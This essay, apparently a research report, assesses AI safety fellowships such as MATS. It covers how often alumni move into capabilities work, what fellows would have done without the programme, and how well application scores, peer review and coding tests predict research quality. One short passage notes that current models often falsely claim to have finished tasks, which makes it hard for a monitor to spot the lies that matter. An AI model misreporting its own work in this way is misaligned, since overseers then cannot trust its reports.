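Fellows don't always need to join a company to do good research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers can do excellent interpretability work on openly available models that are slightly behind the best. He thought access to stronger models mattered more for some other research, such as whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A programme that wanted fewer alumni at leading AI companies could therefore take on more interpretability mentors from outside those companies without hurting the research much.

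### What fellows would have done otherwise

Counting alumni's jobs doesn't show how MATS changed their careers. In his 2023 post for MATS, Kidd argued that most fellows would have ended up working in AI anyway, because the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. If so, MATS isn't responsible for most of the alumni who now do capabilities research. But fellows also generally came from AI safety and effective altruism circles, so many might have gone into safety without MATS.

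In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported what its 63 fellows might otherwise have done that winter. Fellows could give more than one answer, and 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, while 21% named a job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment. These were plans for a few months, so they don't show where the fellows' careers would have led.

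The effect on MATS's record could be large in either direction. Suppose that, of 100 fellows, 80 end up in safety and 10 in capabilities. If 50 would have ended up in safety and 15 in capabilities without the programme, it has added 30 safety researchers and removed five capabilities researchers, which is a gain whatever the break-even ratio. But if 76 would have ended up in safety and two in capabilities, the programme has added four safety researchers and eight capabilities researchers. It would then have done harm if the break-even ratio were above 0.5, even though eight times as many of its alumni work in safety as in capabilities.

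Judging by comments in its 2024 survey, MATS may have moved one former fellow closer to building powerful AI and another further away, so nobody can assume which effect it has. The first would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme and wasn't sure whether that was a good thing. The second had worked as a machine learning engineer and thought they would have improved more as an engineer by keeping that job.

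The programme also gives people skills and credentials that capabilities teams value. In the same survey, 49% of those who described how MATS had helped them get through job interviews mentioned research or technical skills, and 38% mentioned credentials that employers could recognise. Kidd wrote in 2023 that MATS paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants hard questions about AI safety to put off people who only wanted a career in AI. By 2025, Habryka doubted that this was working. He told Kidd that machine learning jobs in industry were among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, so a programme that led to them would attract people who wanted them.

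Some former fellows may still be deciding where to work. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue. The 29% who were doing independent research in 2024 may include others in that position, and an AI company can offer them a stable salary.

MATS could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose 10% of the last people admitted went into capabilities research, compared with 20% of the first people rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests, so this would be some evidence that MATS kept people out of capabilities research. The reverse would suggest that MATS led people into it, which would be a serious problem. The job MATS advertised in September 2026 includes this kind of reasoning, and MATS wants to judge itself by the difference additional fellows make rather than by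 raw counts.

### One recruit or one company

Averages also hide the recruits who matter most. A former MIRI recruiter took on the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops largely in the hope of multiplying their impact through other people. The recruiter's clearest convert went to OpenAI and, they wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, had worked on capabilities ever since.

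The recruiter calls this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that act on the right bodily system but have the opposite of the intended effect. Their favourite example is the chemist Fritz Haber, whose discoveries helped to mass-produce fertiliser, explosives and chemical weapons, and may have both saved and killed millions of people. But they believe AIRCS failed mainly by achieving too little.

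Nobody can work out a ratio from one recruit, and a surprising case like this is easier to remember than several ordinary ones. But the story shows how the same argument can lead people in opposite directions. Someone convinced that AI will transform the world has a reason to make it safe, but also a reason to help build it.

Kidd replied that OpenAI had a better reputation in AI safety when AIRCS was running. He admitted that some of the companies MATS alumni join now might also lose their reputation later. Alumni who count as successes could then count as failures, even if they hadn't changed jobs.

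A founder can matter more than hundreds of employees. One commenter on Kidd's post suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by those who started Mechanize. Kidd preferred other examples, such as Redwood, METR and Apollo. He knew of two sellers of AI training tasks that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras. Elsewhere in the comments, he allowed that these two might be exceptions to his view that safety start-ups seldom do serious harm.

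Not everyone agreed that selling such tasks is harmful. One commenter thought that tasks designed to improve safety could do good, for instance by training models to lie less. Models currently make so many false claims about having finished a job that a monitor can't easily pick out the lies that matter. Habryka was more worried about tasks that only look like safety work. He gave the example of a task that taught a model to navigate Wikipedia, which a company might justify by claiming that it reduced errors.

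Kidd compares these two companies with the roughly 150 organisations that promote AI safety, which gives a tiny nonprofit the same weight as a company that changes the whole industry. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, which would be roughly 45 people. The start-ups that MATS names in its advertisement, such as Apollo and Timaeus, aren't rivals to OpenAI, which is somewhat reassuring.

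MATS's alumni record is reassuring only up to a point because it may not reveal a rare danger. Suppose each of the 446 fellows had a 1 in 5,000 chance of founding a company that did as much harm as 10,000 safety researchers do good. The expected harm would equal the good done by about 890 safety researchers, far more than the 357 alumni who work on safety. Yet there would be a 91% chance that no fellow had founded such a company, in which case MATS's record would look excellent. If the company did only a tenth as much harm, the expected harm would equal the good done by about 89 researchers, and the programme would still do good on average.

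### Counting the benefits as widely as the costs

Those who blame AI safety recruitment for the leading AI companies think a disaster of this kind has already happened. The commenter who made this argument under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cautioned that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were results of recruitment only if one defined it loosely, and that it wasn't clear whether they should count.

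Some support for including Anthropic comes from Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution. He recalled that even people with strict views on AI safety accepted one argument for founding it, that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. But a company also needs investors, who hope for a profit. Even if nobody had worried about catastrophic risk, other people might have started similar companies a little later. Recruitment would then be responsible for the earlier start and for who ran the companies, but not for everything they have done.

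Bergal and Habryka both wanted to count the movement's benefits as well. Habryka's examples were that people concerned about AI risk have a long public record of worrying about it for unselfish reasons, and that others now turn to them to make sense of what is happening. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

They are right that the same rule should apply to blame and credit. If a recruiter is to blame for whatever a convert's company does, the recruiter also deserves credit for whatever a convert's safety organisation does. But a very broad rule can excuse almost anything. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety research took off after ChatGPT, partly because of the attention AI was getting. Under the broadest rule, the companies that sped up AI would deserve credit for all the researchers they alarmed into working on safety.

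The more important questions are how much the movement sped up the arrival of dangerous AI and what people would have done with the extra time. If, without the movement, dangerous AI would have arrived three years later and governments would have begun preparing on their own, the movement would be responsible for a lot of harm. Bergal doubts that it sped things up that much, but neither she nor her critics had a way to measure the effect.

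Commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* had a similar argument. One couldn't imagine humanity surviving without somebody making the problem known, and expected many early attempts to go wrong because the problem is so confusing. Another agreed that silence would have been wrong but thought people could have warned the world with fewer of these side effects. The second view is more useful to funders, who can still choose between programmes even though they can't undo the founding of OpenAI. Even if the movement as a whole has done more good than harm, they could stop funding a programme whose recruits often go on to build more powerful AI.

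## How well selectors can predict good research

Selectors at every gate have to predict which entrants will turn out well. A funder can drop a programme whose alumni turn out badly, but only after several cohorts have gone through it. Researchers have tested how well employers, universities and funding agencies make similar predictions. These selectors usually beat chance, but often not by much, and they struggle most when choosing among applicants who are all fairly good.

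### Evidence from hiring and admissions

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance in the job. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reassessed decades of this research and put the validity of structured interviews at 0.42, work samples at 0.33 and tests of cognitive ability at 0.31. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the job.

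These methods are useful but far from reliable. Suppose scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and an employer hires the better-scoring half of its candidates. With a validity of 0.42, each person it hires has about a 64% chance of being in the top half of candidates on job performance, compared with 50% if it had hired at random.

Psychologists had long thought that ability tests predicted job performance best, and *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes the new ranking as a challenge to 50 years of research. The dispute is about a statistical correction for range restriction. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this makes the connection between scores and performance look weaker than it is.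 Similarly, height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would still help a team choose players from the general public.

Researchers therefore adjust their correlations upwards, and Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had adjusted them far too much. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged Sackett and colleagues' advice not to correct studies of people who already have the job. Another critic objected that the new estimates don't account for how complex a job is. If so, the correlation between ability tests and research performance may be higher than 0.31. Nobody in this dispute claims that any selection method has a correlation close to 1.

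Range restriction has also been a problem in work close to AI safety. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* reports that a student effective altruism group's application scores didn't predict how engaged its fellows later became. A commenter replied that the group would also need to know about the people it had turned away.

Selectors can make poor use of good information. A meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared predictions based on experts' overall impressions of candidates' results with predictions from fixed rules applied to the same results. The experts' predictions were consistently and substantially worse, even when they knew the job and the organisation well. A mentor who looks at an applicant's scores and then follows her instincts may therefore choose less well than if she had relied on the scores alone.

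Results from the training of doctors and scientists are mixed. Brass, Tomaiuolo and Akabas (2025) studied programmes that train doctors as researchers, and found that the measures in applications did not predict how long students took to finish or whether they dropped out. But the programmes had already chosen these students, so range restriction may explain some of this. One medical school offers a better comparison, because some students its selectors had rejected got in through a lottery. The selected students did better in each year of clinical training, and the gap grew. By the end they were ahead in every area except medical expertise.

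### Evidence from grants and conference papers

Grant reviewers judge plans for research, which is closer to what AI safety selectors do. Researchers often begin by measuring whether reviewers agree, because if two reviewers disagree about a proposal, at least one is wrong. Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and found no agreement about which were better. But the NIH had funded all of these proposals, some immediately and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The reviewers were therefore trying to tell excellent proposals from good ones. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because agreement was also low when 412 scientists judged 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down.

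Reviewers at other funders agree somewhat more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was between 0.18 and 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and between 0.38 and 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, according to *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among reviewers of the European Union's Marie Curie grants, so disagreement isn't inevitable. But its causes are hard to identify. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' experience and expertise, the research area and other factors mostly had small effects.

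Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, so a better test is whether their scores predict results. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that grants with better scores led to more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had put in the top 20%. Within that group, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity. If someone picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

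The scores may be more useful than these figures suggest. Fang and colleagues found that each percentile point corresponded to a difference of about ten citations on average. A ten-point gap would therefore correspond to nearly 100 citations, when the typical grant had about 128. Some of that difference may come from changes over the years in how often scientists cite each other. Still, in a field where a few grants produce most of the citations, choosing grants by score can increase total citations even if the scores predict very little about any single grant.

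In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent its review decisions were by giving about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

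The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with 35% for two committees that accept papers at random at the same rate. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the same kind of disagreement from ordinary reviews at ICLR, another machine learning conference, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper matched the 2021 result.

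Stricter selection would have made the results more arbitrary. The two committees in 2021 recommended 29 and 25 papers for special attention, but agreed on only three. That was 8% better than chance, although the organisers also considered how widely a paper would appeal, which is a matter of taste. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, while MATS made offers to about 6% of its applicants in summer 2026, so a second set of MATS selectors might well have chosen a very different cohort.

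Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence found no connection between accepted papers' scores and their citation counts. But among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores had more citations. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of that gap arises because few applications pass, so even reviewers who guess will agree more often on rejections. Still, these results suggest that a programme should reject clearly weak applicants and put less trust in its ranking of the rest.

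### What AI safety programmes have checked

MATS seems to be the only AI safety programme that has published a check of whether its selection predicts good work, and no funder in the field seems to have published one. The check is in the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection data, which has not been peer reviewed, so its results are provisional.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what selectors knew about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The analysis's summary puts this at less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher.

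Even these percentages are probably too high, because the calculation fits a formula to a small group and then measures how well it describes the same group. The formula apparently used five pieces of information about each fellow in the earliest cohort and nine in the others. Random numbers would on average have explained about 9%, 14% and 17%, so chance could account for the earliest cohort's result. Range restriction, however, lowers the percentages, because MATS had already rejected most applicants and the analysis could only include fellows. The analysis also can't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

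Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of good research. Mentors rated fellows separately on research skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in ratings. Many mentors had also helped choose the fellows they rated, and a mentor who liked an applicant's ideas during selection will probably still like them when rating the fellow months later.

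Kidd has said that mentor ratings have consistently risen, but the average was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for all four cohorts in the analysis. Fellows may still have improved, since mentors may expect more of each new group.

Publications are easier to count. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a formula based on applications gave a fellow who later published a higher score than one who didn't 72–78% of the time. That is much better than the 54% for NIH grants, but the formula was again tested on the same people used to build it, as few as 21 of them. The latest cohort had also had only about six months to publish.

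### What it costs to keep out harmful applicants

Even a good filter can reject many useful people when harmful applicants are rare. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme and 50 of them would do harm. A filter that catches 70% of the harmful applicants and wrongly rejects 20% of the rest would stop 35 harmful people and turn away 190 others, or about 5.4 for each harmful one. If the programme has room for everyone, the filter is worthwhile only if the harm a typical harmful applicant would do is more than about 5.4 times the good a typical harmless one would do.

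If only ten of the 1,000 applicants would do harm, the same filter stops seven of them and turns away 198 harmless applicants, or about 28 for each harmful one it stops. So selectors need to know how common harmful applicants are, as well as how good the filter is, and nobody has measured this for AI safety.

The filter in this example is also more accurate than most of the evidence would justify. If its scores follow bell curves, it rates a random harmful applicant as more dangerous than a random harmless one 83% of the time. If that figure were only 54%, as with the NIH scores, and the filter still turned away 190 harmless people, it would catch only about 12 of the 50 harmful ones. The number of harmless people turned away for each harmful one caught would rise to about 16.

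The calculation also assumes that rejected people leave the field. If 25 of the 35 harmful people did the same work elsewhere and half of the 190 others left, the filter would have stopped ten harmful people and removed 95 useful ones.

When places are limited, the answer changes because another applicant takes each rejected applicant's place. Suppose the programme can admit only 100 people, and harmful applicants are as common near the top of its ranking as anywhere else. Without the filter, it admits 95 harmless people and five harmful ones. With the filter, it rejects 19 of the 95 and three or four of the five, then fills their places with the next people on the list who pass. It ends up with about 98 harmless people and two harmful ones.

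The programme loses only the difference between the good that the 19 people it wrongly rejected would have done and the good their replacements do. If each of the original 95 would do 1 unit of good and each replacement 0.9, the total rises from 95 to nearly 96, even before counting the harm prevented. A full fellowship may therefore lose almost nothing by using a filter that would substantially reduce the good done by an open online course.

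This result can reverse if impact is heavy-tailed. If one of the 95 would do 1,000 units of good, the filter has a 20% chance of rejecting her, an expected loss of about 200 units. The filter also keeps out about three harmful people, but that offsets the loss only if they would have done more than about 65 units of harm each.

### Why AI safety is harder to predict

Feedback on AI safety research is slow. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with seven years of citations. If dangerous AI arrives within seven years, programmes won't have time to learn from their mistakes and choose better researchers.

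Experts also disagree about which results are good. MATS wrote in 2023 that defining good alignment research was "very complicated" and needed a post of its own. Without an agreed measure, even excellent selectors will look poor. Suppose an interview score correlates at 0.42 with the real value of someone's research, and a panel's later verdict correlates at 0.5 with that value. If their errors are unrelated, the score will correlate with the verdict at only 0.21. If half the panel rates every project the opposite way from the other half, every project will get the same average rating, leaving no differences for a selection method to predict.

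People in AI safety can disagree about whether a piece of research helped or did harm, whereas in most jobs people at least agree on which results are good. Christiano and Habryka were still arguing about whether RLHF had done more harm than good several years after Christiano had worked on it. A programme that judged research by publications and citations would have counted that work as a success and looked for more applicants like Christiano.

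### Predicting skill and predicting harm

Almost all of this evidence concerns skill or quality. Applying a harm threshold instead requires predicting whether someone will publish a dangerous technique, reassure people who should be worried, or start a reckless company. Structured interviews have a validity of 0.42 for job performance, but nobody has shown that they can predict any of these outcomes.

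Selecting for skill may even raise the proportion of people who pose a danger. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are careless with dangerous findings, carelessness is unrelated to ability, and only the most able 200 applicants will ever discover anything dangerous. Ten applicants, or one in 100, would then be both careless and able enough to pose a danger. A programme that perfectly identified the most able 200 would admit all ten, so one in 20 of its fellows would pose a danger.

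The 2021 NeurIPS experiment includes a rare test of whether reviewers agree about possible harm. Among the papers that went to two committees, one committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers received flags from both. That is still more than chance would produce, since random flags would have overlapped on fewer than one paper. The flags covered ethical problems in general, and the organisers blamed some of the inconsistency on uncertainty about what to flag, so clearer instructions might help. But these reviewers had a finished paper to read, whereas selectors have to judge the possible harm of work that the applicant hasn't started.

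### Following people on both sides of a cut-off

Comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one could show how a programme affects people's research as well as where they work. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

MATS, for example, could compare the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 who most narrowly received offers. Before looking at any results, it would decide what to measure and for how long, for instance jobs, publications and risky releases over five years. Judges who didn't know who had been a fellow would rate the research, including whether it had done harm. MATS would have to find people who never became fellows, and perhaps pay them to answer its questions.

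Each mentor's group at MATS ranks its own applicants, so the study would have to compare people by their distance from their own group's cut-off. Some people on the waiting list may get places later, but the main analysis should still count them in the group without an initial offer. Moving them would put the luckiest or most persistent people on one side, which could bias the comparison.

This comparison would show how a place at MATS affects people near the cut-off, but not whether its selectors rank applicants correctly. To test the ranking, the programme could hold a lottery, as happened by accident at the medical school. It might draw 20 fellows at random from the 200 applicants just below the cut-off, then compare them with fellows chosen in the normal way. If both groups did equally well, mentors could stop spending time on fine distinctions between applicants. Fang and colleagues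 suggested a lottery among the top 20% of NIH applications for this reason, and New Zealand's Health Research Council already used one for some of its grants.

One round could detect only large effects. If 80% of the people just above the cut-off went on to work in AI safety, compared with 60% of those just below, a study with 63 people in each group would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference. Effects on harm would be harder to detect because harm is much rarer. If admission raised the share of people who did serious harm from 2% to 5%, the study would need about 585 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which would take MATS more than nine rounds at 63 per round. Several programmes could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, but they would first have to agree on what counts as harm.

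## What an entry test should measure

People have to agree on what selectors should predict before they can test how well selectors predict it. In November 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong discovered that they disagreed about the same cohorts of fellows. Kidd thought each cohort was better than the last, while Habryka thought the recent ones kept getting worse. This was partly because Kidd cared most about whether fellows could carry out research, and Habryka about whether they understood why AI might be dangerous.

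### Better fellows or worse ones

In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), and that MATS had become stricter in choosing mentors. He also said that fellows' coding scores, mentors' ratings of them and their later job placements had consistently improved.

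Habryka thought it "very very obvious" that the median MATS fellow had got worse. He assumed that MATS knew this and accepted it in exchange for larger cohorts. He claimed that, by the end of a recent programme, half of the fellows couldn't really say why AI might be an existential risk and lost interest when anyone talked about AI strategy. He allowed that they might be better machine learning researchers, but considered them worse contributors to AI safety.

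Kidd said the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience, but he agreed that the programme had changed. MATS had moved from theoretical towards empirical mentors, and he would bet that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow spent much more time on experiments relative to reading about strategy. He thought this was good. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but few fellows took much interest.

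One commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for money to stay on after the main programme. Kidd answered that MATS had given 75% of the last cohort a six-month extension, and someone asked what percentage had applied. If everyone applied, MATS turned down one in four applicants, but if only 80% applied, it turned down one in 16.

Simon Lermen was a fellow in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025, and he guessed that the quality of the fellows had gone down slightly. He met excellent people the second time, but fewer who impressed him a lot. Some of the 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though he believed most were very concerned. When he polled them, a significant minority seemed to have preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger. Lermen's memory and an informal poll are limited evidence, but they support a weaker version of Habryka's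 claim.

Lermen also remembered more very incompetent people in the earlier cohort. If so, Kidd could be right that the typical fellow has improved, while the programme achieves less. Suppose an early cohort of 60 had 40 fellows who produced nothing, 17 who produced 1 unit of good research each and three who produced 100 each. In a later cohort of the same size, 59 fellows produced 2 units each and one produced 100. The median rose from 0 to 2, but the total fell from 317 to 218. In a discussion of the summer 2023 programme, someone commenting on behalf of MATS said it was plausible that the top one to five fellows were responsible for most of the impact. If they were, we can't learn much from Kidd's averages or Habryka's median.

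Concern about the risk could also have become rarer even if MATS had not changed how it selects applicants. Another commenter pointed out that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and were waiting for something like MATS. Most of them have now applied, so later cohorts contain more people who discovered the subject recently.

### What a low acceptance rate shows

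An acceptance rate depends on how many people apply as well as on how good they are. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 300 applicants, 90 of them excellent. A few years later it is a well-known route to a good job, and 2,300 people apply, but still only 90 are excellent. The acceptance rate falls from 33% to 4.3%, although perfect selectors would choose an equally good cohort both times. Real selectors make mistakes, and if they wrongly rate 2% of the other applicants as excellent, they make about four mistakes in the first round and 44 in the second, so the cohort gets worse as the rate falls.

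The length of the form also matters, because a short one attracts people who are only mildly interested. For summer 2026, MATS told people that its general application should take one to two hours. Going by the two figures for summer 2025, nearly four in ten of those who started an application didn't finish it. The acceptance rate had risen again by summer 2026, to 5.7%, but that doesn't prove that standards had fallen. When a commenter objected that the rates were no answer to Habryka, Kidd said he had never meant them as counter-evidence on their own.

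Mentors' ratings are better evidence because they describe the fellows themselves. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned analysis of the programme's data, reports that 22% of fellows in summer 2024 had an average rating of at least 8 out of 10, followed by 33%, 25% and 40% in the next three cohorts. The share rose overall, but not as steadily as Kidd described. The analysis is on a separate website from MATS's own, and Kidd may have been using other figures.

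Habryka had another explanation for any rise in ratings. He guessed that more of the mentors now wanted only machine learning skill, and that MATS had become good at finding it. Kidd said this was basically correct, and called it "a feature, not a bug". So higher ratings suggest that mentors are getting the fellows they want. That is success by Kidd's standard, but it doesn't answer Habryka's complaint. Habryka also asked whether MATS had ratings over time for individual mentors, which would be an easy way to remove the effect of new mentors with different tastes.

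### Technical skill

The best argument for selecting on technical skill is that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out. A participant in a LessWrong discussion made this argument and added that alignment experiments now need complicated training set-ups, so a fellow must be a strong engineer to be of much use. The participant also thought that someone without technical skill would have poorly grounded opinions about AI.

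Others replied that senior researchers have had spare ideas for years, and that the field still lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. Both sides can be right, because a mentor may have 20 ideas that each deserve an experiment but none that would make a superintelligent system safe. More engineers would help her test them faster, but wouldn't help her notice that she needs a different kind of idea.

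This has been a practical problem at MATS. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations featured interpretability. A critic of the programme at that time said the field would now be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into interpretability when they couldn't judge how useful it was. MATS later shifted away from interpretability, which raised the critic's opinion of the programme.

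Skill tests also suit some careers better than others. When MATS asked that cohort's mentors, they thought 77% of their fellows could produce a paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team and 16% could found a new safety organisation within a year. Habryka believes large organisations press programmes to supply them with junior staff, when the field also needs people who can lead.

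MATS's old coding test, a commercial one from CodeSignal, seems to have been a poor guide even for research. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with their later results in three cohorts. Applicants who passed the mentors' bar outscored those who didn't in 70–78% of pairings. But among those who became fellows, scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02), probably in part because selection had narrowed the range of scores.

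In the summer 2025 cohort, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety and for commitment to the mission (both correlations were −0.33). Selection alone can produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that good programmers care less about the danger. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 100 code well and understand the risk, 100 only code well, 100 only understand the risk, and 100 do neither. If a programme admits everyone with at least one of these strengths, all the weak coders it admits understand the risk, but only half of the strong coders do, even though the two qualities were unrelated among the applicants.

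The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight, and MATS has since used other coding tests. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one for autumn 2026 that asked applicants to write good evaluations of a language model's output. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores other people reported online, but still won a place. For winter 2027, MATS tells applicants for its empirical track to expect a coding assessment of three to five hours.

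MATS ranked applicants for the empirical track by a composite score before the summer 2026 streams saw them. The score was 50% research skill, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. It did not include applicants' understanding of the risk or their motives, although MATS had asked about both on an earlier form. It also multiplied research skill by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the streams' topics, so a physics graduate with excellent research on magnets would have lost 40% of her research skill score.

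No single formula suits every mentor. According to the overview of the unsigned MATS analysis, interpretability streams weighted mathematics and research skill heavily, while control and oversight streams preferred software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports roughly no correlation between the composite score and results on a separate take-home test among the 87 people who took it. Those 87 had already passed the composite's cut-off, so this is weak evidence against the composite.

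### Understanding the risk and caring about it

Habryka says he feels "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk. The main reason to test for this concern is that fellows will make decisions for decades after MATS can no longer influence them. In the related discussion, a participant who shared his view called motivation by far the best way for an early-career programme to steer people it can't hold to account later. People without that motivation tend to follow pay and prestige, which often lead to capabilities research.

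The defender of technical skill disagreed, arguing that people who are indifferent to existential risk can still build good tools for alignment researchers, just as a contractor can build a laboratory without caring about the science. They may take pride in the work or find it interesting. The reply was that someone who wants interesting work to be proud of can find it more easily by building powerful AI. The defender later conceded that mentors probably choose whoever will finish the current project, and that MATS might need to look after the longer term itself.

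That division seems right. A contractor's motives matter little because the contract ends. A fellowship is meant to start a career, so its selectors have more reason to ask where the career will go. But concern about AI doesn't guarantee that the career will take a good direction, as the MIRI workshop participant who went to OpenAI showed. An applicant may also explain the danger perfectly without caring about it, or worry intensely about a scenario that makes no sense.

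In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors' groups later ranked 15.1% of the applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of courses and programmes applicants had taken part in was barely better than chance at predicting who would be ranked. The paper favours keeping the question about AI risks as an effective screen that takes few resources to run.

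The cohort hadn't yet done any research, so the result shows only that applicants who did well on this question were more likely to impress mentors. The scoring also favours applicants who agree with MATS's priorities. Someone who has read widely and concluded that those priorities are wrong will get a low score, as will someone who guessed. This is a real drawback in a field whose critics already complain that selectors think alike. References raise a similar problem, because the kind most strongly associated with selection came from someone at an AI safety organisation, and a newcomer without connections can't easily get one.

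Lermen suggested a closed-book test instead. Without internet access, applicants would answer basic questions, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might develop a drive for power, or why training might give an AI strange and unpredictable preferences. Some versions of his questions asked why people should expect a particular danger "or why not", so a thoughtful sceptic could also do well. He would also be impressed by anyone who could explain a leading safety thinker's views from memory.

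The defender of technical skill thought such questions would be easy to game, and that there were much better tests of people's values. An applicant could learn good answers in an afternoon, as people do for job interviews. But they would also learn why AI might be dangerous, so if half of a cohort really can't explain the risk, even a test that people can cram for would help. A pass wouldn't prove that an applicant cares about the risk.

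An examiner can make memorised answers less useful by changing the case. For instance, she might describe a model trained to run a warehouse and ask what goals it could learn, then remove one of the applicant's assumptions and ask what changes. Applicants who have understood the argument can adapt it to the new case. This test still measures only understanding, but it is harder to fake than a statement of motivation.

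MATS used to require more background. In 2023, it said fellows needed to know about as much as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, a standard introductory course. One month into the programme, they also had to submit a plan naming the threat they were trying to reduce and explaining how their project would help. Lermen recalled taking an online course before his first cohort but not before his second. Teaching everyone the basics would make an entry test less necessary, though he doubts a short course would do much for someone who has never seriously thought about where AI is heading.

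### Curiosity about how intelligence works

Richard Ngo, a MATS mentor, isn't convinced that concern about existential risk is the right test for technical researchers. He would rather find people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, in the abstract or in neural networks. He says concern is sometimes a good sign of that desire, but people shouldn't confuse the two.

Ngo didn't see much of this curiosity at MATS. At a recent cohort's poster session, most of the projects looked fairly shallow to him. He admitted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but few projects seemed to be heading that way. He singled out one fellow for attempting deep, rigorous work, though he thought the fellow had started from the wrong assumptions. By this standard, an applicant can be both promising and mistaken, and a test that scores applicants against a reference answer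 would miss such people.

Curious people may be more likely to produce the new ideas that critics say the field lacks. They also need less instruction, since they will keep working on a question after the stipend ends. But curiosity doesn't reliably predict whether someone will end up working on safety or capabilities. AI companies offer the largest models and many unsolved puzzles, and a researcher who understood how intelligence works might make it much easier to build. Nate Soares of MIRI had this worry about publishing basic theory. Ngo's criterion therefore appeals most to people who think deep understanding helps safety more than capabilities.

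Habryka partly agreed with Ngo. He said he had mostly been thinking of people he would hire for his own organisation, who need to share its mission. He felt less strongly about this for the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme like MATS that aimed at an ambitious understanding of intelligence. Another commenter said this sounded like PIBBSS, an existing fellowship. Different programmes can use different criteria, so the field doesn't have to settle on one.

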